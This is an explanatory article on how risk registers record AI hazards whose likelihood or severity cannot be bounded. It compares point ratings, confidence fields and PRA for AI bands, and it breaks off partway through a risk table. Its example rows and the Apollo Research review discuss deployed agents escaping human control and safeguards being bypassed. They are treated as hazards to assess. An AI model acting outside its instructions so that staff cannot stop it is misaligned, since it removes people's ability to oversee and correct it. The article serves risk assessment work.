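# Recording AI hazards whose likelihood or severity cannot be bounded: point ratings, ranges and unknown levels in risk registers

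## What a risk register records, and which AI hazards resist bounds

A risk register is a table of what could go wrong with an organisation's project or product, with one hazard per row. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon. For each hazard, assessors record a likelihood, a severity, the evidence for both, the controls in place and the person responsible for the row. Banks, hospitals, engineering firms and government departments keep registers, and organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the format. For many AI hazards, the format works about as well as it does elsewhere. For some, the evidence rules out almost no value of likelihood or severity, but the form has room for only one level or number. Assessors can then enter their best guess, a range, or a statement that the value is unknown, and their choice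 affects every later calculation and decision.

### What goes into an entry

A recent public example is the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance mainly for government departments that design, buy or run AI products. It includes a spreadsheet workbook where teams record each risk, its assessment and the actions they will take against it. A department that already has a register may keep using it, as long as staff can see and update the risks, mitigations and owners there.

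Filling in a register row is one step in risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The organisation estimates likelihood and severity during analysis, then evaluates them against criteria it set during planning.

International standards define "risk" differently, which affects what each row of a register describes. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The UK toolkit is closer to ISO 31000, since its risks are future events that affect a team's objectives. The safety definition is a better fit for hazards that reach well beyond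 the organisation. Its two components are likelihood, the probability that a stated harm occurs within a stated period, and severity, the size of that harm in deaths, money or levels on a scale. Both require a specific harm, so "the model misbehaves" has no likelihood until someone states what harm would follow and by when.

The toolkit has five levels for each. The money column below is one of its several impact measures. Others cover downtime, staff turnover, complaints and reputation.

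| Level | Likelihood | Probability | Impact | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | under 5% | Negligible | under £10,000 |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5–20% | Minor | £10,000–£50,000 |
| 3 | Possible | 20–50% | Moderate | £50,000–£200,000 |
| 4 | Likely | 50–80% | Major | £200,000–£1 million |
| 5 | Almost certain | over 80% | Catastrophic | over £1 million |

These scales are ordinal, meaning their levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Level 1 of the likelihood scale spans 5 percentage points and level 3 spans 30. The risk score is nevertheless the product of the two level numbers, so a risk at likelihood 3 and impact 4 scores 12 out of 25. Teams may also weight scores by category. A risk matrix is a grid that turns a likelihood level and a severity level into one risk level. Risk matrices have known faults but remain very common. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025),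 in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, cite the matrix in the UK's National Risk Register, which places pandemics and cyber attacks on the same grid. They class the method as semi-quantitative because assessors attach numbers to judgements that remain qualitative.

A team compares these numbers with its organisation's risk appetite, which is how much risk of each kind the organisation will take on, graded in five steps from "averse" to "eager". It then avoids the risk, limits it, transfers it to a third party or accepts it. Under the toolkit, a team accepts only risks within tolerance, and takes no further action on them. It may therefore record a hazard with too low a score and do nothing about it until the next reassessment, for instance after a change to the underlying model.

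Under UK government guidance, impact and likelihood "must be scored between 1 and 5". According to the guidance, AI projects lack historical data, and teams should combine any existing records with model testing, expert judgement and user trials. Where an impact has no natural measure, they should consult experts and "assign a sensible impact score". The guidance provides no entry for a risk that a team has examined but could not score.

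An evidence field helps somewhat. "Strength of knowledge" is risk scientists' term for how well founded an assessment is, and *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) presents it mainly as an aid to people outside the assessment team, who have to decide whether to gather more data or change a plan. A rating of 3 based on years of records calls for a different response from a 3 that someone guessed in a meeting. But the evidence field is recorded separately from the score and isn't used when likelihood is multiplied by severity.

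### What "cannot be bounded" means

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where one can list the outcomes but has no basis for assigning probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from this distinction in *Dark Speculation* and argue that advanced AI goes beyond it, because nobody can list all the outcomes either. A claim that an AI hazard "cannot be bounded" may mean that there is no basis for assigning probabilities, that the list of outcomes is incomplete, or that the severity has no upper limit. These problems affect different parts of a register.

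**Likelihood.** The likelihood, *p*, is the probability that the stated harm occurs within the stated period. For a fair die, the evidence fixes *p* at a single value. More often it supports an interval, such as 0.05 to 0.2. A likelihood cannot be bounded when the evidence is compatible with every value from 0 to 1, or with so much of that range that it rules out none of the five levels. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) gives the example of a model that can write code. Anyone can foresee that somebody will try to bypass its safeguards and have it write malware, but it is unclear how to attach a probability to this before the model is in wide use.

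A probability is "not boundable" when there is so little evidence that one careful expert may say 1% and another 60%, and nothing yet observed counts heavily against either. A standard objection is that if a probability is a degree of belief, an assessor can always state one. Touzet and colleagues recommend that assessors do so by collecting expert beliefs under a formal protocol, then updating them as test results come in. This is reasonable where there is evidence to update on. But "not boundable" describes the state of the evidence, so it can apply even if someone could name a number, and it can stop applying when better evidence arrives.

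An assessor may be confident that a harm would be at least very large but have no defensible upper limit for its severity. The toolkit's level 5 has no upper limit, so losses of £2 million and £2 trillion get the same entry. The number of deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but that limit doesn't help rank hazards.

Carpenter and colleagues borrow a model from insurance in which catastrophes arrive at a rate of λ per year, each causes a random loss *Z* with mean ξ, and the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. They assume that ξ is finite, but for some loss distributions it is infinite. In the Pareto distribution, a common choice for losses with rare extremes, the chance of a loss above *z* is (*m*/*z*)^α, where *m* is the smallest loss and α determines how fast large losses become rare. The mean is α*m*/(α − 1) when α exceeds 1, and infinite otherwise. It is twice the smallest loss when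 α is 2 and eleven times the smallest loss when α is 1.1. Telling an α of 1.1 from an α of 1 requires many observed extremes, and for most AI catastrophes there are none. Using the worst case on record instead is also unsafe, because it assumes that nothing worse than the past can happen, a habit that Carpenter and colleagues, following Nassim Taleb, call the "Lucretius problem".

A risk register records likelihood and severity for each scenario it lists, so it has no place to record them for a scenario missing from the list. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) separates uncertainty about how likely the effects of AI are from uncertainty about what the effects will be and whom they will reach. Drug regulation mostly faces the first kind. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, doctors know what liver damage looks like and need a trial to estimate the probability that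 a new drug causes it. Advanced AI involves both kinds. In probability theory, an analyst can assign numbers only to events that somebody can describe and tell apart.

*Dark Speculation* mainly proposes a way to reduce the number of catastrophes missing from the list. It sorts catastrophes into those already observed, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. One group writes detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the last class, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates a rate and a loss for each. The precedent it cites is terrorism insurance in the United States. The government there has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened, a car bomb that spreads caesium-137 over Atlanta, in a scenario that specifies the street corner and the wind speed.

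Suppose an analyst who does no organised scenario writing would still notice a given catastrophe with probability π. If the catastrophe has a rate of λ per year and a mean loss of ξ, the analyst understates the expected annual loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average, and this is the gain from scenario writing. With invented figures of π = 0.25, λ = 0.02 and ξ = £500 million, the full expected loss is £10 million a year, of which the analyst misses £7.5 million on average.

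This is a good argument for writing scenarios but a weaker one for trusting the resulting numbers. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate losses but not a probability, so it is a precedent for only half of what the proposal needs. The model allows for error in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that the errors average zero, and the paper acknowledges that without an actual catastrophe there is "no reality check". Most important for a register, events that nobody has imagined stay outside the estimate however many rounds the two groups complete. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an analyst who has done the exercise may become overconfident about what remains.

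### Why AI hazards run into all of this

The short record is part of the explanation. Carpenter and colleagues estimate the rate of an observed type of event as the number of events divided by the years of observation, and the variance of that estimate as the rate divided by the years of observation. For a catastrophe that has not yet happened, both are zero, as if the hazard were certainly harmless. A more careful calculation assumes that events arrive independently at a constant rate. In that case, *T* years without an event rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*T* per year. Three years without an event therefore leave open any rate up to about one a year, and a rate of one a year means a 63% chance of at least one event in the next twelve months. Levels 1 to 4 on the toolkit's scale all remain possible. Even this calculation overstates how much the record shows about next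 year, because the model in service then will probably not be the one that was observed.

Testing can substitute for a historical record, but it narrows estimates of likelihood and severity less than one would hope. Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave because they designed its parts, whereas developers fit a model's internal structure to data. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers therefore lack a full blueprint of the model's logic, and that observing its outputs in a laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere, with real users or alongside other AI systems. Tests also tend to measure capabilities, such as performance on a biology benchmark. A capability is a source of harm, but estimating the likelihood of harm for a register requires knowing who would misuse the model, what else they would need, and which safeguards would hold. Carpenter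 and colleagues discuss an exercise from a 2024 RAND report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in which teams playing malicious groups planned a biological attack, and access to the language models of the time made little appreciable difference. That result is specific to the teams, models and task involved, and is little guide to what the same teams could do with a later model.

Some of this uncertainty depends on who is assessing the hazard. Touzet and colleagues list unequal access among the causes of uncertainty, since outside researchers usually cannot examine a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer may therefore be able to bound a likelihood that an auditor or regulator cannot.

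Severity is also hard to bound because harm can spread beyond where it starts. Zanotti and colleagues use a scheme from disaster planning in which risk depends on the hazard, the people and assets exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. For an earthquake, planners can map the zone and count the buildings. They can't do this for a general-purpose AI system, because people use it for tasks its developers did not foresee, often through free public services. Neither the number of people and assets exposed nor their vulnerability is known in advance. One harm can also cause others. For example, damage to a power grid can disrupt transport and then financial markets. Carpenter and colleagues' model assumes that catastrophes occur independently, and they mention such cascades as a limitation.

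This does not apply equally to every AI hazard. Zanotti and colleagues accept that ordinary risk assessment may be feasible for some systems, such as those that follow explicit symbolic rules in a controlled setting. Many hazards from large models are also familiar and have a claims history, so a single level summarizes them fairly.

### A small register for illustration

The register below has one hazard of that familiar kind and two of the other. **All its values are invented.** It uses five-level scales for likelihood and severity and a period of one year. It omits controls and owners because they do not affect the comparison of formats.

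| Entry | Hazard | Likelihood (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Customer-data leak through an AI support tool | 4 | 2 | Several past leaks from similar tools, with known costs |
| H2 | Help to a weapon maker | Not boundable | 5 | Capability tests; no confirmed case |
| H3 | Loss of control over deployed agents | Not boundable | Not boundable | Laboratory tests; no agreed set of scenarios |

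H1 is ordinary. On the toolkit's bands, a 4 and a 2 would mean a 50–80% chance of a loss between £10,000 and £50,000.

The harm in H2 is a mass-casualty attack by someone who built the weapon with the model's help. The assessors are sure of the severity level because any such attack belongs at the top of the five-level scale. They cannot put an upper limit on the number of deaths, but the scale has no way to show that. They also cannot tell whether the attack is a remote possibility or a probable one.

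H3 covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) acting outside their instructions in a way that staff cannot promptly stop. The result could be anything from an hour of lost work to a catastrophe, so every severity level remains possible, as does every likelihood level. Both ranges are wide partly because the row covers scenarios that nobody has finished listing.

The toolkit's formula gives H1 a score of 8, but it can't produce a score for H2 or H3 until somebody decides what value to put in the open cells.

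## Point ratings and what they leave out

A point rating is a single level or number entered for likelihood or severity. Assessors can choose one for H1 with little risk of serious error, but the order of hazards in the register depends on which ratings they choose for H2 and H3.

### From two judgements to one score

The UK toolkit multiplies its two level numbers, and Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, found that most users of matrices do the same. He found no guidance on what the formula should be, only the shared property that the score never falls when either category rises. In his example from the US Army, likelihood is weighted 0.4 and consequence 0.6, with no reason given. Wall describes the result as a weighted product, but the scores in the matrix fit a weighted sum. For example, an "almost certain" event (5) with "negligible" consequences (1) scores 2.6, which is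 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1.

Some AI developers use longer formulas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chip maker NVIDIA's framework, which scores each hazard from 1 to 64 as likelihood × severity × observability. The framework also gives the formula as frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability). The evaluation gives NVIDIA 0% for a precisely defined risk modelling method because the framework has a scoring table but does not make clear how assessors score each component. Small differences in a rating can change who must approve a model. In NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which also rates whole models, a level 4 model needs approval from a business unit leader and a level 5 model needs it from an independent committee.

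A point rating can also be a single probability, such as 3% within a year. Multiplication then has a clear meaning, since a 3% chance of losing £2 million is an expected loss of £60,000. An assessor who is unsure of the probability can average over the values that seem credible, and that average is enough to calculate the expected loss if the size of the loss is known.

If the loss is uncertain too, averaging likelihood and loss separately may give the wrong expected loss. Suppose an assessor of H3 finds two cases equally credible. In one, the agents are weak, with a 10% chance of a £10,000 loss. In the other, they are capable, with a 90% chance of a £1 million loss. The average likelihood is 50% and the average loss is £505,000, so the product of the two point ratings is £252,500. The expected loss is actually £450,500, the average of £1,000 and £900,000. The point ratings understate it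 by almost half because likelihood and severity rise together. If the more likely harm were the smaller one, they would overstate it.

### The example register with guesses filled in

H1 scores 8. H2 scores 5 if the assessors guess a likelihood of 1, and 10 if they guess 2, so their guess determines whether a possible mass-casualty attack ranks below or above a customer-data leak. On the UK toolkit's scale, the border between the two levels is a probability of 5%, and nothing in H2's evidence column shows whether the true probability is higher or lower. Two careful teams could therefore read the same capability tests and rank the two hazards in opposite orders.

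The guess also changes the label that managers see. The Business Services Organisation (2026), which supports health and social care in Northern Ireland, publishes a matrix that uses the same multiplication and has four grades. H1 is "high" on this matrix. H2 is "moderate" if its likelihood is guessed to be 1, "high" at 2 and "extreme" at 3 or above.

An assessor has to guess both the likelihood and the severity of H3. Of the 25 possible pairs of levels, 11 rank H3 above H1, the data leak, 12 rank it below, and 2 produce a tie. Choosing the middle level on both scales gives H3 a score of 9, one point above H1.

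### Why multiplying levels is undefined

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to multiplying likelihood and severity ratings. He uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales, in which an ordinal scale allows only comparisons of order. Adding and subtracting require an interval scale, such as temperature, and multiplying requires a ratio scale, such as weight or probability. Writing 4 for "likely" and 2 for "minor" makes multiplying them look reasonable, but the numerals are still only names for categories.

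Ordinal levels are still useful. *AI Harmonics* (2025) recommends them for the severity of AI harms because they require only an order, and the "distance" between psychological, financial and physical harms may not be meaningful. That is also a good reason not to do arithmetic with the levels.

Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well as labels for the levels, so readers learn nothing about the hazards from a ranking that changes with the numbering. Krisper lists several numberings, including one that starts at 0 and one that doubles at each level. The table applies them to the example register, along with simple addition and the Army's weights.

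| Way of combining the levels | H1 | H2, likelihood guessed as lowest level | H2, likelihood guessed as second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Multiply, levels numbered 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Multiply, levels numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Add, levels numbered 1 to 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.4 × likelihood + 0.6 × severity | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

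With the lower guess, H2 ranks below H1 in the first two rows, ties with it in the next two and ranks above it in the last, although the judgements about the hazards are the same in every row. In the second row H2 scores 0, because a likelihood numbered 0 makes the score 0 whatever the severity.

A designer can avoid much of this by making each level a fixed multiple of the one below. If each likelihood level covers ten times the probability of the level below, as in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), and each severity level covers ten times the harm, then adding the two levels is equivalent to multiplying the underlying probability and harm, to within the width of the bands. The UK toolkit's levels do not rise by a fixed multiple. Moving from level 3 to level 4 on either scale raises the score by a third, but it raises the middle of the likelihood band from 35% to 65%,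 which is less than double, and the middle of the money band from £125,000 to £600,000, which is almost five times as much.

### Cox's results on risk matrices

Better numbering would not fix every problem with risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of risk matrices in general, defining the true size of a risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, both on proper numerical scales. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%).

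Even a risk matrix with four cells can put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5, and true risk is their product. A hazard is "high" if both values are above the cut, "low" if both are below it and "medium" otherwise. Every high hazard then has a true risk above 0.25 and every low hazard a true risk below 0.25, so the matrix always orders a high and a low correctly. It doesn't guarantee the correct order for any other pair. For instance, a medium hazard may have a risk of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a low one a risk of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, a random pair has a 2 × ¼ × ¼, or one in eight, chance of being one high and one low. Under that assumption, the hazard with the higher rating still usually has the higher risk, so the matrix is coarse but better than guessing.

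Part of the problem is what Cox calls "range compression", where very different risks get the same rating. Level 1 on the UK toolkit's likelihood scale includes both a 1 in 25 chance and a 1 in 25 million chance. For H2, that difference could matter more than anything else in the row.

A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. On the toolkit's bands, H1's expected loss is at most 80% of £50,000, or £40,000. A hazard with a 4% chance of a £10 million loss has an expected loss of £400,000, ten times H1's maximum, but it scores 1 × 5 = 5 and ranks below H1. Krisper repeats Cox's example, which applies a US military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The weekly spill gets the higher rating, although the smaller spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

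Cox's most serious result concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate his argument with hazards whose frequency equals a constant minus their severity. With a constant of 0.75 and the same four cells, a hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05 and a risk of 0.035, and is rated medium. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but is rated low. Every medium hazard has a risk below 0.125, and every low one has a risk of at least 0.125. Whenever the matrix gives two of these hazards different ratings, it therefore puts them in the wrong order, which is worse than ordering them at random.

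Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many, if not most, uses of a matrix, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst harms and so make them rare. Cox, quoted by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, accepts that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together.

Vatanpour and colleagues also tested how much damage the fault does in practice. They placed twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit in a matrix, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The low category contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold spread, but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order by category. The researchers found a reversal only after adding four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine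 them. These results are reassuring for hazards like H1 but much less so for H2, because the infections had estimated frequencies and the researchers tested only how much information a matrix loses by grouping them.

Cox worked out what a consistent colouring of a risk matrix would require, and *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), on the blog Eight to Late, explains the argument. Every risk in the top category, red, should exceed every risk in the bottom category, green. A small increase in likelihood and severity should not take a hazard straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least at the two extremes. They cannot always share a colour, because points of equal risk lie on a curve (likelihood × severity = constant), while cell borders are straight horizontal and vertical lines. Only one three-colour scheme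 meets all the conditions on a 3×3 matrix, and only one on a 4×4. In both, the whole row for the lowest likelihood is green, however severe the harm.

So on a consistent matrix of this kind, guessing the lowest likelihood for H2 puts a mass-casualty attack in the bottom category. However, the theorem assumes that severity has a maximum, and the toolkit's level 5 has none. The cell for likelihood 1 and impact 5 includes both a one-in-a-million chance of losing £2 million (an expected loss of £2) and a 4% chance of losing £1 billion (an expected loss of £40 million). Because the cell contains larger risks than some in the red corner and smaller risks than some in the green corner, it can be neither red nor green. It has to be an intermediate colour, which gives readers almost no information about the hazard. In practice, many organisations colour their matrices inconsistently. A review in the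 Journal of Petroleum Technology found this problem in most of the papers it examined.

A sorted list can also be a poor guide to spending. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) compares working down a priority list until the money runs out with choosing the best set of measures for the budget. The two methods can select different measures when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, the top two safeguards on the list might both fail against the same kind of attack. A cautious organisation may do better to replace one of them with a lower-ranked safeguard that would still work against that attack.

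Wall adds that even correct values for likelihood and severity are not enough for a decision, which also depends on how much the decision maker minds each outcome. He simulates the cost of earthquakes over 20 years and applies a formula for a person who weighs losses more heavily than gains. The risk is significant if the person counts any cost above 20 units as a loss, but not if that threshold is above about 27.8. The colours of a risk matrix also reflect a preference of this kind, which may be the designer's rather than the decision maker's.

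### Two ways to handle hazards that do not fit

The Australian government's AI impact assessment tool covers proposed uses of AI in public agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* guidance for the tool says assessors should "choose the higher rating" when they are uncertain or disagree about a rating. It warns that underestimating a risk at this stage could lead to inadequate management.

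An earlier pilot version, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, includes a matrix that uses words instead of arithmetic. On it, H1 ("likely" and "minor") is a medium risk. H2 is medium if an attack is "rare" and high at every other likelihood, so its rating still depends on the guessed likelihood. Under the higher-rating rule, H2 is high, and so is H3, which could otherwise be anything from low to high.

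Choosing the higher rating when in doubt is sensible for a first screening, and it rewards a team for finding evidence that would justify a lower one. The rule works best when the doubt is between two neighbouring levels. When every level remains possible, a poorly understood hazard gets the highest rating, and its entry looks the same as one for a hazard known to be both likely and severe. The guidance also sets an AI project's overall rating to its highest single rating, so one such hazard can determine the result for the whole project. Assessors record their assumptions and doubts in a written explanation, but this doesn't affect the rating.

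Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, instead left out the hazards whose economic damage they could not estimate. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, then plotted only the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate. For six of these they used an estimate already in the literature, and for the other six they made a rough calculation.

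Their graph plots severity against persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. It looks like a risk matrix but has no likelihood axis, and the report doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is. The researchers used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so all 12 points lie on a diagonal line and the graph effectively has one dimension. They converted dollars to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion). The least damaging scenario, at $30 billion, scores about 71, and human extinction, at $550 trillion, scores 100, so a gap of 29 points represents damage about 18,000 times as large.

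Where several estimates existed, the researchers drew error bars showing a 50% confidence interval. Some bars are too short to see, and two scenarios have no bar because they had only one estimate. A point with no visible bar may therefore mean either that the estimates agree closely or that there was only one.

The omissions matter more for a register. The researchers judged some scenarios so uncertain that a point estimate would probably not be meaningful. They put human disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over society to AI systems, outside the report's scope "due to its uncertain nature". It is honest not to invent a number, and the report is open about this, but the graph doesn't show the 28 scenarios that failed the concreteness test, and a scenario was more likely to fail if its outcome was hard to specify. Extinction accounts for 4 of the 12 points, and Stix and colleagues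 acknowledge that it may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

All 12 points lie above about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment, and Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not cover smaller events. That inference is weakened because the other 28 scenarios might have fallen anywhere, including below the threshold. H3 would probably not be on the graph, since its row has no agreed scenarios to price.

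### The case for points, and the confidence field

Point ratings still have advantages. Assessors who must choose a level have to consider what the evidence supports, a question they could avoid if they were allowed to leave the cell open. Single values are also easy to sort, which helps with ranking risks, one of the purposes of a register. Ziosi and colleagues list setting priorities for risk reduction among the uses of risk management. Talbot (2018), a practitioner who responded to Cox's criticisms, argues that matrices can be very effective for getting timely results in a workshop, although inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings with them.

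A numerical point can also be checked against events. If an organisation gives a hundred hazards a 10% likelihood and thirty of them occur, its assessors are underestimating. A level 3 rating cannot be checked this way until somebody defines it as a range of probabilities. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) bases the matrix for public hazard warnings on probabilistic forecasts, so that forecasters can evaluate their warnings afterwards. Such checks help little with H2, because a year without an attack is about equally consistent with likelihoods of 1% and 10%.

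Assessors can address much of the criticism of point ratings by adding a confidence field, where they write "low confidence" next to their best guess. This partly answers Krisper's objection that one level cannot express doubt spanning several levels. However, "low confidence" next to a 2 might mean that the true level is somewhere between 1 and 3, or that it could be any level.

The field also has to remain usable when assessors sort the register. For example, they might guess a likelihood of 1 for H2 and the middle level on both scales for H3, and then sort by score.

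| Rank | Entry | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H3, loss of control over deployed agents | 9 | Low |
| 2 | H1, customer-data leak | 8 | High |
| 3 | H2, help to a weapon maker | 5 | Low |

If a committee reviews only entries that score 8 or more, it sees H3 with its warning but never sees H2, even though H2's low confidence was the best reason to look at it again. The confidence field therefore helps the committee correct guesses that are too high but not guesses that are too low, which are more dangerous.

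The Australian pilot has a similar weakness. Assessors write a rationale of up to 200 words for each risk, and a contact officer then recommends for or against a full assessment. Comments on the recommendation are optional, so it can leave out any doubts the assessors recorded. The executive who endorses it confirms that the supporting analysis is satisfactory, so a diligent executive will find the doubts in that analysis.

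An organisation could build confidence into the score instead. Halving the score of every low-confidence entry would cut H2 to 2.5 and push the least understood hazards further down the list. Raising those scores would correct that, but the organisation would have to decide by how much, and a large enough increase would have the same effect as Australia's higher-rating rule.

It is better to apply a separate rule before sorting, such as sending every low-confidence entry to the committee whatever its score. The committee then reviews H2 because of its confidence field, and its guessed score of 5 doesn't affect the decision.

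## Recording a range instead of a point

A range shows the assessor's uncertainty within the likelihood or severity field itself, so readers don't have to rely on a confidence note beside the score. It may be a band fixed in advance by the scale's designers, an interval whose ends the assessor chooses, or a distribution, which also gives the relative probability of each value. More detailed ranges require more knowledge, which the claims history can supply for H1, the data leak. H2 and H3, the weapon and loss-of-control hazards, have no such history, so assessors rely on assumptions, which are harder to notice in more detailed formats.

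### The bands of PRA for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) came to prominence in the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear industry now relies on it. Engineers divide a possible accident into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each event and combine the estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* presents PRA for AI, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment's version of the method for general-purpose AI systems. AI models lack the failure records that traditional PRA draws on, so the framework uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities, partly to avoid false precision about unprecedented events.

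Assessors fix a period, such as one year or five, then work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could harm. For each item, they imagine the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else constant and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from what the system does well, such as devising an effective scam, and from what it does badly, such as giving flawed predictions to the managers of a power plant. This produces a set of scenarios, each a chain of steps from a property of the system to a harm.

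Assessors then rate the harm at the end of each chain on six levels. The thresholds below are minimums. The full scale also covers lost jobs, environmental damage, war and social disorder.

| Severity level | Name | Deaths | Damage | Reference example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1+ | $10 million+ | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20+ | $200 million+ | A plane crash |
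| 3 | Severe | 700+ | $7 billion+ | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | A pandemic worse than Covid-19 |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | A third world war |

The death thresholds above level 1 come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on) and rounding the results. Because the multiplier grows, the bands widen towards the top. Level 1 runs from 1 death to 20, while level 5 covers a more than 140-fold range, so 4 million deaths and 400 million get the same rating. The framework's designers chose this growth to reflect how harm from AI could cascade from a local incident to the whole world. The damage figure for level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since the figures for levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all work out at $10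 million per death.

PRA for AI has nine likelihood levels. Level 8 is a probability of at least 1 in 10 over the chosen period, and each level below it is ten times less likely, down to level 1, which runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. Level 0 is for the provably impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. Assessors can compare a scenario with familiar events, such as rolling a six on a die (level 8), a natural pregnancy with triplets (level 5), or an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hitting Earth in a given year (level 1). Levels 0 to 6 and part of level 7 all fall within the UK toolkit's lowest band, so PRA for AI distinguishes between rare hazards that the toolkit groups together.

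To choose a likelihood, assessors estimate each step in the chain, given that the earlier steps have happened. In a simplified example from the paper, the probability of a harmful scenario is:

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Test results can inform the estimate for a single step. If red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that figure as partial evidence of how likely a misuser is to get past it. That likelihood also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Even a precise test result is therefore weak evidence of the yearly likelihood of H2 unless the assessors know how many people will try and how often.

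Dividing a scenario into steps can still give an upper limit on its likelihood, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor. If a model lacked a skill that the attack requires, the likelihood would be low whatever the other factors were. The framework allows arguments of this kind, but they are hard to make because, as the paper points out, tests can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers may have failed to draw out an ability that the model has.

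In PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, team members make their estimates separately, then compare the assumptions behind any large differences. They don't have to agree. The team keeps the highest estimate that remains after the discussion, to avoid understating the risk. The summary report card also shows only the highest result when several scenarios fall under the same group of system properties. The framework therefore directs readers to consult the report card alongside the written scenarios and a count of all scenarios by severity and likelihood.

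This is close to the Australian rule of choosing the higher rating when in doubt, but it is better because someone has to defend the high estimate to colleagues first. But it discards information. If one assessor makes a good case for likelihood level 2 and another for level 7, the final rating uses level 7, and only the supporting documents can show that they disagreed by five levels. The highest result also depends on how many scenarios the team examines, because examining more can raise it but never lower it.

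The main weakness of bands as a record of doubt is that their width does not depend on the evidence. A hazard with decades of records and a hazard with none both get a tenfold likelihood band. The paper presents this fixed width as a convenience, since assessors do not have to quantify the uncertainty of each estimate, and leaves formal error bars to future research.

### How the risk table treats these bands

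PRA for AI converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

| Likelihood level (lower limit) | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (1 in 10) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 (1 in 100) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 (1 in 1,000) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 (1 in 10,000) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 (1 in 100,000) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
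| 3 (1 in 1 million) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
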